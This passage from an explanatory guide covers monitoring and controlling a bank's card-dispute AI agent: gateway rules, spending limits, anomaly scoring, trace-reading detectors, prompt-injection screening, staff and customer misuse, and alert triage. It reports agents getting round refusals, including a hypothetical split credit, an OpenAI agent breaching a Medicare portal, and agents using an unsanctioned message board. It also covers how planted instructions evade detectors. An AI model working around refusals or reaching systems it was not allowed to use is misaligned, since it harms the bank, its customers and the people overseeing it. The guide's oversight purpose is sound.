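The gateway can't refuse a call that the agent never makes, either. Mayer Brown report that, under the OCC's framework, a purpose statement may separate what an agent can do alone from what requires "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". To check whether the agent escalated when required, the bank has to look for a missing call after the run ends. If a customer disputes $700 and the agent sends a letter refusing the claim, the letter passes all four rules, but the run breaks line 5 of the purpose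 statement because the agent never called `escalate`.

Failures caused by a missing action can be common. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that missed their goal without raising an error in simulated airline and retail customer service. With a small Llama model, only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. But the proportion depends heavily on the agent and the task. With GPT-4.1 on telecom support tasks, 87% of failures contained an action that made the goal unreachable. A bank can't assume either pattern, so it needs checks during and after each run.

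### When a refused call is a warning

A refused call does no direct harm, but it is evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Suppose the bank logs 20 wrong-account reads a week without blocking them, then sets the gateway to refuse them. The dashboard's count of wrong-account reads would fall to zero, even if the agent mixed up customers as often as before. Those errors would now be counted as refused calls, so the bank should read the two indicators together.

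What the agent does next helps to explain a refusal. Suppose the gateway refuses calls in 60 runs in one week.

| What the agent did next | Runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the call and finished the case | 41 | It had confused two accounts |
| Repeated the same call | 12 | A loop, or a faulty rule |
| Called `escalate` | 4 | It had reached a limit and asked for help |
| Tried another route to the same result | 3 | It was working around the rule |

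In one of the last three runs, the agent might have proposed a $620 credit without approval and then, after that was blocked, two $310 credits. The prior-approval rule would block those too, but someone should still review the run that day, because the agent might next try something that no rule covers.

An incident in Australia followed this pattern. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal had refused the agent certain information before it got in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, adds that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health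 and Welfare. In September, the deputy prime minister had said the agent's contact with the institute appeared normal.

Each Australian organization could see only its own part of this, but the agent's operator could have connected the two. A bank is in the operator's position with its own agents, so it should count refusals across a whole run. One refusal from each of three tools may be more significant than three from the same tool.

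### Limits on totals

Forty $490 credits, each for a separate $490 dispute, would pass all four rules and cost the bank $19,600. A limit on total credits can catch them, but only if it adds up credits across disputes.

The agent's 12,000 weekly credits, averaging $90 each, would total about $1.08 million. Forty extra credits spread over the week would add less than 2%, which nobody would notice. They would stand out if the agent issued them all in one hour, since an average hour has about 71 credits worth $6,400. If they all went to one customer, a limit of $1,000 per customer over 30 days would block the third credit. The bank would need a total for each shop to detect them if they went to forty customers who all named the same shop.

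The period a limit covers also matters. A limit of $1,000 per customer per calendar day would allow two $490 credits just before midnight and two just after, a total of $1,960 within minutes. A rolling limit over the last 24 hours would allow only two of these credits.

Credits that cluster just below $500 are another clue. If 2% of credits are normally between $450 and $500, the bank would expect 240 a week in that range. Forty more would bring the count to 280, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 100. The bank could detect the problem from this count even if the credits had no customer, shop or employee in common, but it wouldn't know which 40 to investigate.

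Totals are also useful for actions that move no money. An agent can call `read_transactions` sixty times in one dispute without breaking the right-account rule, but a limit of, say, 12 reads per run would stop it much sooner. The bank could set similar limits on letters to one customer.

These limits miss actions spread thinly over many weeks, customers and shops. They can also stop legitimate work. If a shop's payment system charged 300 customers twice, the total credited for that shop would jump, even though every credit might be correct. A person would then have to confirm the fault and raise the limit for a few days.

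### Scoring the order of tool calls

A run can satisfy every rule and limit but still be unusual. One simple way to measure this is to count how often each tool followed every other tool in the reference period. The percentages below are invented, and a dash means the agent never took that step.

| Last step | Read | Credit | Letter | Escalate | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of run | 97% | – | – | 3% | – |
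| Read | 42% | 32% | 23% | 3% | – |
| Credit | 2% | 1% | 97% | – | – |
| Letter | 1% | – | 1% | – | 98% |
| Escalate | – | 50% | 45% | – | 5% |

The bank can turn each percentage into a score that rises as the step gets rarer:

```
step score = -log2(probability of this step, given the last one)
```

A step with a probability of 50% scores 1, one with 25% scores 2, and one with 1% scores 6.6. The run's score is the sum of its step scores.

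| Normal run | Score | Odd run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → read | 0.04 | Start → read | 0.04 |
| Read → read | 1.25 | Read → credit | 1.64 |
| Read → credit | 1.64 | Credit → credit | 6.64 |
| Credit → letter | 0.04 | Credit → read | 5.64 |
| Letter → end | 0.03 | Read → credit | 1.64 |
| | | Credit → letter | 0.04 |
| | | Letter → end | 0.03 |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **Total** | **15.7** |

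In the odd run, the agent issued two credits in a row, went back to the transactions and issued a third. One run in 53,000 would follow that exact sequence, compared with about one in eight for the normal sequence.

Long runs get high totals even when each step is ordinary. Eight reads followed by a credit and a letter would score 10.5. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for this, giving 0.6 for the normal run, 1.0 for the long one and 2.2 for the odd one. But an average can hide one strange step in a long run, so the bank should also record the highest step score. Naagarajan and Streif scored runs by their most unusual step, although other ways of combining the steps worked better on most of their datasets.

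A step that never occurred in the reference period has a probability of zero, which makes its score infinite. The bank can assign it a small probability instead, such as one in 10,000, which scores 13.3.

This method would miss the Lopez error. In that run the agent read twice, issued a credit and sent a letter, which is the normal sequence in the example. The table contains no account numbers, so it doesn't distinguish reading the wrong file from reading the right one. The bank could split each tool into variants, such as reads of the case account and reads of another account. But with three variants per tool, the number of possible steps would rise from 25 to 169, and many would have too few examples for a reliable estimate.

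Rare steps are also often harmless. With 12,000 credits a week, one credit would follow another about 120 times, perhaps because a customer disputed two charges together. Roughly 750 runs a week would contain a step with a probability of 2% or less, which is too many to treat each one as an emergency.

More complex models can compare an agent's steps with the task as well as with each other. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small neural network on several thousand normal sequences of agent steps, some from banking tasks. The network took account of the order of the steps and reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94, while standard methods that averaged a run's steps scored at most 0.69. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and 1 is perfect.) The network needed 32 milliseconds per run, so a bank could use a similar one to check a run before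 a credit posts.

Those results probably overstate how well the method works. A language model created the anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs, and real faults may be less obvious. The score also fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten. On two outside collections of failures, the network flagged 86% and 92% of cases, but neither collection contained normal runs, so these tests did not measure false alarms.

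### Models that read traces

A language model can read the customer's complaint, the tool calls and the final letter together, so it might recognize that a vanished purse means a theft. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), created at the evaluation company Patronus AI, is the best-known test of whether models can find errors in traces. Four people with software experience labelled 841 errors in 148 traces from agents that researched questions on the web (the GAIA tasks) or fixed faults in software (the SWE-bench tasks).

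Each model received a whole trace and had to report the location and type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved a joint accuracy (both location and type correct) of 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces, or 11% overall. Three of the eight models could not process the longest traces.

TRAIL is a harder test than a card dispute would be. Its research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens and its software traces 617,000, and accuracy tended to fall as traces got longer. In the $620 dispute, the agent read about 24,000 tokens across five model calls, which is close to the length of the shortest trace in TRAIL.

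Later results depend more on how the model reads the trace than on which model does it.

| System | Research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| AgentCompass, several stages (2025) | 23.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

*AgentCompass* (2025) describes a system that analyses traces in stages. The GPT-5.4 results come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's system, the model grades each span separately against fixed questions, such as whether a tool call achieved its purpose. It also grades the whole run, because some faults don't show in a single span. In one example, the span-by-span check found a badly formed tool call but missed that the agent kept repeating a failed approach. Similarly,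 if an agent made 60 reads while handling a dispute, each read could look reasonable by itself.

The jump from about 15% to 62% is large, but Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and were testing their own company's system. Their accuracy figure is the share of reported errors that match a label, so a system could score well while missing many errors. They also found faults in TRAIL's labels. For example, annotators sometimes assigned a malformed call to the model's span and sometimes to the tool's.

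A bank's traces may also be messier than the test material. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces a newer test that started with 2,790 runs, 68% of which contained at least one error. The final set of 1,000 cases excludes runs with problems such as missing records and incomplete tool outputs. A bank can't discard such traces, because a missing record may be part of the problem.

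Training a model specifically to find faulty steps seems to help. In *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), small general-purpose models correctly identified the faulty step less than 10% of the time, while a model of similar size trained on examples of good and faulty runs did so 54% of the time. A version trained without one type of task detected faulty runs of that type about as well as a version trained on it, but found the exact step only 38% of the time, compared with 53%. A bank would therefore want training examples from its own agent. The faults in this study were artificial, and half the runs contained one, which is far more than a bank should expect.

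Real failures are rare, which is a serious problem for all these detectors. Naagarajan and Streif built one that measures how far a model's internal state is from its state during successful runs. When they set it to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts were correct if one run in 20 failed, but only 6% if one in 100 did. If 1% of the card-dispute agent's 20,000 runs failed, the detector would find about 126 of the 200 failures and raise about 1,980 false alarms.

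The detector is still useful for choosing which runs to review. Reviewers would expect to find five failures in 500 random runs and about 30 in 500 runs flagged by the detector. The bank would still need its random reviews to estimate the overall failure rate. This detector also requires access to the model's internal state, which a bank usually lacks if a supplier runs the model.

A bank can test a vendor's detector by comparing it with simple baselines, such as counting the steps in a run. Naagarajan and Streif tested several methods of detecting failed runs, measuring the chance that each would rank a random failed run as more likely to have failed than a random successful one. Guessing would score 50%. Their own detector scored 79%. Counting steps scored 72%, better than their versions of two published methods that look for loops (67%) and unusual patterns of steps (62%). An LLM judge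 scored 43%. It called 99% of runs failures, perhaps because success depended on the final state of a database, and both good and bad runs could end with the same polite message. In such cases, the bank would do better to check the ledger than to rely on an LLM judge.

A vendor's claim to find the faulty step also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. On the retail tasks with the small Llama model, always naming the last step matched the labeled faulty step 96% of the time.

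### Detection delays in the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026, none involving a bank's agent, show how long an unexpected action can go unnoticed. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal OpenAI system with internet access and without the usual safeguards of public models. A card-dispute agent with four tools behind a gateway has far fewer ways to cause trouble.

The Medicare case has the best-documented dates. Information Age gives them in Australian time, so it dates the breach to 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

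| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

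Two signals existed on the first day: the portal's refusals and OpenAI's record of the run. The government's systems did not detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past runs. According to Information Age, the company started that review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Hugging Face attack, rather than an alert about this breach, seems to have led OpenAI to look at the record.

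OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Of the 83 days before the warning, 29 came after OpenAI had documented the incident, so better detection alone would not have removed the whole delay. A bank that measures only the time to the first alert would miss any delay before someone reads the alert or passes it on.

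Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had been responsible for breaches dating back to April. The oldest breach therefore became public three to four months after it happened. Detecting it took at most that long, and possibly less, since a company can know about an incident before disclosing it.

An August report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board. The sign of this was traffic between agents, which checks on one run at a time could easily miss because a single message may look harmless. A bank with several agents could count the total connections all its agents make to any destination outside their purpose statements.

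Delays like these would matter even for a minor fault. OpenAI took 54 days to document the Medicare breach. In that time, a card-dispute agent that opened 20 wrong files a week would open about 154, but the right-account rule would block the first one.

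## Detecting misuse by customers, staff and outsiders

The gateway's rules can't stop an employee who logs a false dispute to look at a neighbour's spending, because the agent itself does nothing wrong. To detect misuse, a bank has to know who started the run, what that person was entitled to ask for, and what the agent read before it acted.

### Identity and authority on every call

A fraud at an Indian bank shows why each user needs a separate identity. *A midnight arrest and the anatomy of a bank fraud* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) describes a branch manager who gave an officer her password so that he could finish the day's reports. He could then start a transaction as himself and approve it as her, and he allegedly stole 160 million rupees over three years. If an AI agent uses a person's password, the bank's systems similarly can't tell the agent from the person.

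*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead. With delegation, the agent's access token (a digital pass that one program presents to another) names both the person and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the agent gets this token by sending its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server. The server issues a token with the two identities in separate fields, usually `sub` and `act`.

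The token should also contain the limits of the agent's authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a signed token with a scope, an expiry time and an address where other systems can check whether the user has withdrawn it. For the $620 dispute, a token issued after the approval might contain:

```
sub        E-1182 (the employee who opened the case)
act        card-dispute-agent
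case       D-20417
scope      credit A-55D2, up to $620
approval   AP-3308
expires    5 minutes after issue
```

Every call needs this information because each tool determines separately whether to act. If the agent passed the case, but not the token, to a second agent that writes letters, the mailing system could identify only the second agent as the source of the request. *AI Identity* reports that a project at NIST lists the lack of a standard format for such chains as an obstacle to adoption. A bank can define its own format, but may lose the chain when a call reaches a vendor.

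Separate grants also make it easier for the bank to cut off a suspected employee without stopping a shared agent for everyone else. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that can withdraw one grant while the agent keeps any access that an independent grant still supports. But a valid token shows only who made a request, so the bank needs other evidence to judge whether the reason was honest.

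### A customer who learns which story wins

Suppose a customer notices that the card-dispute agent gives a credit, without asking for a photo, to anyone who says that a parcel arrived empty. She makes the same claim about three more purchases and posts her wording online. The evidence is in the complaints, the agent's decisions and whatever the shops send later, provided the bank can join them by customer and case. Three indicators would help:

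- **Near-identical claims:** claims that closely match one another customer won in the last 30 days, divided by all claims.
- **Repeat credits:** customers with three or more credits for the same type of dispute in 90 days, divided by all customers with a credit.
- **Changed stories:** refused charges that the customer disputes again for a different reason, divided by all refused charges.

Software can compare two claims by splitting each into overlapping three-word phrases, then dividing the number of phrases they share by the total number of distinct phrases. "My parcel arrived but the box was empty" and "The parcel arrived but the box was empty" share five of their seven distinct phrases, or 71%. A customer could get a much lower score by having a language model reword the claim, so the bank should also compare the facts, such as the reason, the type of goods and the missing evidence.

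Honest customers also send similar claims. If a shop charged many customers twice, they would all describe the same problem, and some would copy a template letter from a consumer website. Verifi's *The evolution of first-party misuse* notes that people dispute legitimate purchases because they don't recognize or remember them, as well as to abuse the system.

Estimates of how often customers cheat vary widely. Many concern chargebacks, in which a customer's bank takes a card payment back from the shop. In Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026), merchants attribute 43.8% of their chargeback losses to "friendly fraud", but in the company's own data it accounts for 86% of chargebacks. Chargebacks911 sells help with chargebacks, and it concedes that most cases lie on a spectrum of intent. Visa's figure is 14% for the chargebacks that financial institutions initiate. The definitions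 differ too much for a bank to use any of these figures as its expected rate.

A rise in disputes isn't good evidence of cheating. Mastercard reports that 83% of card issuers see customers' growing awareness of the dispute process as a cause of rising chargebacks.

The bank can check whether a customer's story alone is enough to get a credit by adding pairs of disputes to its fixed test cases. The two disputes in each pair should have the same evidence but different wording. If the agent credits one and refuses the other, the bank should fix the agent, for example by making it ask for a photo, before looking for dishonest customers.

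### An employee who reads accounts without a reason

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the bank Intesa Sanpaolo €31.8 million in March 2026 after an employee looked up customers without a business reason. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows that simply counting lookups can miss misuse. PPC Land (2026) reports 6,637 lookups of 3,573 people over 460 working days. That is about 14 a day, which wouldn't look strange for someone who serves customers.

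Intesa Sanpaolo's alerts relied mainly on the number of queries in a given period, and the bank first detected an employee's unusual activity after more than 19 months. The lookups continued for another six months. An order by Garante Privacy (2024) describes how the bank's privacy staff analysed the employee's queries in February 2024, two months before the last one. In a statement quoted by The Star's *Italy data protection agency fines Intesa Sanpaolo $36 million over data breach* (2026), the Garante said the lookups "went undetected" by the bank's internal controls.

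With an agent, an employee could get a summary of a whole file from a single request, and the customer database might record only the agent's login. If the employee's identity is on every call, the bank can calculate these indicators for each person:

- **Records read per case:** customer records the agent opens for the employee, divided by the employee's cases.
- **Cases without contact:** cases the employee opens with no recent call, message or visit from the customer, divided by all cases the employee opens.
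- **Abandoned cases:** cases the employee closes without a decision after reading the agent's summary, divided by all cases the employee opens.

Counting the records an agent reads per case would help detect an employee who asked it to search widely, but not one who wanted a single file. Ion (2026), in *O bancă cunoscută, amendată după ce un angajat a accesat ilegal conturile*, reports that Romania's data protection authority fined Banca Transilvania about €5,000 after an employee read one customer's statements at someone else's request. The investigation began with the customer's complaint. A count would not have exposed this access, but a check for contact with the customer might have.

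An employee may have an innocent explanation, such as covering for a sick colleague, handling the most complicated disputes, or helping a customer who rang a direct line that keeps no record. It therefore makes sense to compare employees with others in the same role, and to ask about a missing contact record before assuming misuse.

The Garante also wanted lower alert thresholds for politicians and other prominent customers. These might have given an earlier warning, since the employee looked up 34 national politicians and 43 other well-known people. But those 77 were only about 2% of the people affected. Roughly 2,450 were connected with the employee's personal or professional life around Bari, and lower thresholds for prominent customers would do little to protect people like them.

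### An outsider who plants instructions

Prompt injection could arrive in any receipt, email or invoice that an outsider adds to a dispute file. If the trace includes an identifier for each document, an investigator can see which ones the agent read before a tool call. The order of events doesn't prove that a document caused the call, but the bank can test this by rerunning the case several times with and without the document, using test copies of the tools, and comparing the agent's actions.

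One useful indicator is the share of tool calls containing an account number or address that appears only in an outside document, though a change of address in a customer's genuine letter would also trigger it. Another is the share of runs in which the agent issues a credit after reading an outside document, compared with similar disputes that have no such document. Strong evidence from a shop could also raise this share.

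The bank can also run a detector, a small model that screens documents and tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors and two LLM judges on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking tasks, τ-bench simulates retail and airline customer service, and BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and code. The last three columns of the table below show how many planted instructions each system caught with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.

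| System | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the default setting | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (the larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| LLM judge (Llama 3.1) | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

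A bank that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have a detector that missed almost every attack on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, and Liu concludes that detectors work best on text in the same form as their training data. False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks. A bank can measure its own false-alarm rate with little effort by running a detector on its agent's harmless tool results.

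Some false alarms are hard to anticipate. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only "Password updated." In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of combined defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly because they contained language that resembled instructions. An invoice that tells customers where to send a refund request could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

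False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of texts and the agent reads five independent texts per run, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

```
1 - 0.99^5 = 0.049, or 4.9%
```

That would affect about 980 of the 20,000 weekly runs. In Liu's test, PIGuard's false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks.

These detection rates would probably be lower in real use. Liu used published attacks, which an attacker who knew the detector could improve, and set each threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test. *PVDetector* (2026) uses a random sample of 100 harmless queries to set a threshold for at most 1% false alarms. That sample is so small that a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would flag at most one of the 100 queries about a fifth of the time.

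Detectors are also weak against text that someone plants to influence the decision on their own claim. One of Liu's judges caught only 1% of the instructions meant to change how a model carried out the user's task, although it was prompted to look for unwanted actions, and a different prompt might have worked better. For the card-dispute agent, the gateway can block a credit to a stranger's account even if a detector misses the planted text, but it would not block an undeserved credit to the right account.

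Language models have some resistance to planted instructions. Callsign, which sells fraud-prevention software, cites tests by the security company Zscaler in which 4 of 26 models made payments after reading such instructions. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, describes agents' resistance as "not nearly good enough" for access to accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The institute was arguing against customers' own agents, but a bank's agent that reads outside documents faces the same threat.

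### A customer's own agent

Some customers now give a personal AI agent their banking password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that such agents mostly follow their users' instructions, but that one called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. The card-dispute agent could therefore receive a well-written dispute that the customer knows nothing about.

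National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes how four American firms responded to these agents in October 2026. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup bar outside agents from acting in customer accounts, though some read-only access remains. Wells Fargo instead changed its terms so that, from 24 November, it treats anything an agent does as authorized by the customer. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* cautions that the reports behind these moves don't establish widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses.

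An agent that logs in with a customer's password has the customer's permissions and leaves no separate audit trail, so the bank has to infer its presence from behaviour. One sign is a session with fast, regular responses. A person might take 10 seconds to two minutes to answer each question, while an agent might take two or three seconds every time. The bank can also count disputes that customers fail to confirm when it asks them through a separate channel, such as a registered phone.

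Schwab already uses a simpler indicator. According to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, its chief executive expects a daily report of how many times the firm has had to block an agent. National Law Review reports that such agents try to move client money 10 to 20 times a week. A count of blocked agents leaves out those that passed as people, so a fall could mean that fewer agents tried or that more got through undetected.

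People who use screen readers, password managers or saved answers can also appear machine-paced. Even when software is at work, it may be doing what the customer wants. In the CBS News report, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, distinguishes agents that users have authorized from rogue agents that could amount to cyberattacks. A machine-paced session is therefore a reason to ask the customer for confirmation, but weak grounds for refusing a claim.

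A separate channel for these agents would remove much of the guesswork. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* cites Robinhood, an investment platform whose accounts for agents isolate the customer's funds, set limits and include a kill switch. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes payment protocols that could help a bank check an agent's authority. In one from Google, a signed mandate ties the customer's permission to a particular transaction. Until customers' agents use such channels, the bank still has to monitor the ordinary channel.

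### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 10 of the week's 20,000 runs involve misuse. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

```
real alerts    0.90 × 10      =   9
false alerts   0.01 × 19,990  = 200 (rounded)
all alerts                      209
share real     9 / 209        = 4.3%
```

Fewer than one alert in 20 is real, even though the detector classifies 99% of runs correctly. This is because misuse, like failed runs, is rare.

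A second signal can help a great deal if it comes from different evidence. Suppose the detector looks for unusual lookups, and the bank also checks for a missing customer contact, which flags 80% of misused runs and 2% of honest ones. If the two signals are independent, the contact check will flag 7.2 of the detector's 9 real alerts and 4 of its 200 false ones. About 64% of the alerts flagged by both would then be real.

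| The bank raises an alert when | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags a run | 9.0 | 200 | 4% |
| Both signals flag it, and they are independent | 7.2 | 4 | 64% |
| Both signals flag it, but they tend to make the same mistakes | 7.2 | 60 | 11% |
| Either signal flags it | 9.8 | 596 | 2% |

The third row applies if the contact check wrongly flags 30% of the honest runs that the detector has already flagged. This could happen if staff who cover for colleagues open unfamiliar accounts and also forget to log calls. Two prompt-injection detectors with similar training data could also wrongly flag the same honest runs, so a text detector is better paired with a different kind of check, such as one for unfamiliar account numbers in tool calls.

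If the bank requires both signals, it misses about three of the ten misused runs instead of one. It can vary the requirement with the consequences of acting on a signal. Either signal could be enough to hold a large credit until someone has looked at it, but an accusation against an employee should need at least two.

### Staff surveillance and unfair flags

A serious drawback of checks on staff is that records meant to expose snooping can also be used to manage people in ways they never agreed to. A bank that logs every request to an agent could rank its employees by speed or question anyone whose habits changed. Outside banking, Garante Privacy found in 2026 that Amazon used a platform linked to attendance records at an Italian warehouse, which prompted managers to interview employees, for instance when they returned from an absence.

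The same authority fined Intesa for weak controls on staff access, so a European bank that doesn't monitor this access also risks a penalty. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen concludes that access outside an employee's normal scope should require a justification or a check beforehand, and that logging it afterwards isn't enough. Intesa later took this approach by introducing a prompt for staff who open a file outside their portfolio, requiring a branch director's approval if the customer isn't present, and masking some data.

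Asking employees for a reason seems fairer and more effective than profiling everyone's behaviour. The card-dispute agent could refuse to start a run for an employee until the case contains a record of customer contact or a supervisor's approval. Fewer employees would come under suspicion, because the bank would have less unexplained access to investigate. The bank should also tell staff what it records, limit who can see the indicators for named people, and forbid the use of those indicators in performance reviews.

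Customers face a different risk, which is that a detector can flag one group far more often than another. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.9% of the 19,000 disputes in English and 3% of the 1,000 in Spanish, perhaps because more Spanish-speaking customers rely on templates or translation software. That makes 171 false alerts in English and 30 in Spanish. The overall rate is still 1%, but disputes in Spanish make up 5% of the total and 15% of the false alerts. A check for machine-paced sessions could similarly produce more false alerts for blind customers who use screen readers.

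American Banker raises the question of who is accountable if an agent's decisions create disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. Before switching on misuse checks, the bank should name the person accountable for any disparate impact they create. It should also measure false alerts separately for each group it can lawfully identify, and drop or adjust any signal that mainly reflects how people write or which tools they need.

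A flag should lead to a question or a human review, never to an automatic refusal. With 200 false alerts for every 9 real ones, a bank that treated each flag as proof would refuse far more honest customers than cheats. The customer should be able to explain, and a false flag shouldn't count against their next claim. This will let some cheats keep their credits, but refusing honest customers is costly too. Javelin's *Chargebacks* (2026) reports that 76% of issuers saw customers use their cards more after winning a dispute that didn't involve fraud.

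## From alert to intervention, and testing whether the monitoring works

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of share orders to the market by mistake. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician put new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last, which still held a defective function from years earlier. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but nobody acted on them. The market opened at 9:30, and in about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares while processing 212 customer orders. It eventually lost over $460 million.

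Knight had the information it needed, but it hadn't designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them. Its main risk monitor didn't display account limits or raise automatic alarms. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. Senior staff saw the position growing, and engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

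The card-dispute agent can't lose money nearly as fast. At two runs a minute and $500 a run, it could pay out about $60,000 an hour without approval, but that would still come to about $10 million over a week.

### Giving each alert an owner and a deadline

Triage means sorting alerts by how soon someone has to act. The bank could use three levels for this agent:

| Level | Example | Owner | Deadline to start | If nobody starts in time |
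|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Credits pass $20,000 in an hour | Duty operator in card operations | 5 minutes, day or night | The gateway keeps refusing credits |
| High | The agent tries another route after a refusal | Senior analyst | 4 hours | The head of card operations takes over |
| Standard | A wrong-account read, or a run flagged for possible misuse | Analyst | One working day | The risk function takes over |

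Each alert's owner should be a named person on a rota, because people who share an inbox can all assume that someone else has replied. If an alert concerns an employee, it should go to investigators outside that employee's department. Whoever closes an alert should record whether it was real, false or unclear, so the bank can measure how often each detector is right.

Some alerts are too urgent to wait for a person. A circuit breaker is an automatic cutoff, in this case a gateway rule that refuses further credits once they total $20,000 in any 60 minutes. A normal hour has about $6,400 of credits. If a fault made the agent credit $500 in every run, the breaker would trip after about 15 minutes. Knight's $2 million limit would have been much more useful if it had triggered an automatic cutoff.

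### Five ways to restrict an agent

Stopping the agent is the safest response to an alert but also the most disruptive, so the bank needs some milder ones.

| Response | Example | Who may order it | Unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval | A person approves every credit | Duty operator | Proposed credits wait in a queue |
| Cut a limit | The limit without approval falls from $500 to $100 | Duty operator | Larger credits go to the queue |
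| Remove a tool | The gateway refuses `issue_credit` | Duty operator | The agent prepares the case and staff issue the credit |
| Roll back a version | The bank restores configuration 30 | Head of card operations | Staff finish open runs; new ones use the old version |
| Stop the agent | The gateway refuses every call | Duty operator | Staff take over every case |

The risk function, as the second line, should be able to order any of these interventions over the business's objection, and the business should need its agreement to lift one. Internal audit should not order any of them, so that it stays independent, but it can report a failure to act to the board. According to Tolomia, examiners have asked banks which people or roles may step in during a system failure, so the bank should keep an up-to-date list of them.

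The bank should make the first three changes at the gateway rather than in the prompt, because a prompt instruction such as "issue no credits today" works only if the faulty agent obeys it.

Rolling back can make a problem worse. Knight's engineers did this when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. An agent's old prompt may not suit a new version of a tool, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model. It is usually safer to remove `issue_credit` first and test the older configuration before restoring it.

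If the bank stopped the agent at a random moment, about three runs would typically be unfinished, one active and two waiting for approval. Staff should check the ledger and the mailing system before they finish these cases, because a customer may have received the credit without the letter, or the reverse. The bank should also cancel pending approval requests, or a restarted agent could issue a credit that an employee has already posted by hand.

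The cases that arrive during the stop are a bigger problem. In four hours, the bank would receive about 476 disputes, which would take staff 119 hours at 15 minutes each. Legal deadlines for answering customers don't pause while the agent is off. National Law Review advises banks to have tested fallback procedures for incorrect operation as well as for outages.

### Approval before an action and supervision during it

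The OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Approval gives more protection for each action but takes much more time. If staff spent three minutes approving each of the agent's 12,000 weekly credits, the work would take 600 hours a week, or 15 full-time employees. The 900 proposals that now go to staff take 45 hours.

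Supervision is cheaper, but `issue_credit` takes 0.6 seconds, so nobody can intervene while it runs. The bank can give supervisors time to intervene by holding each credit for 30 minutes before it posts, a delay few customers would mind. About 36 credits would then be waiting at any moment, and a supervisor who noticed that they all named the same shop could cancel them together.

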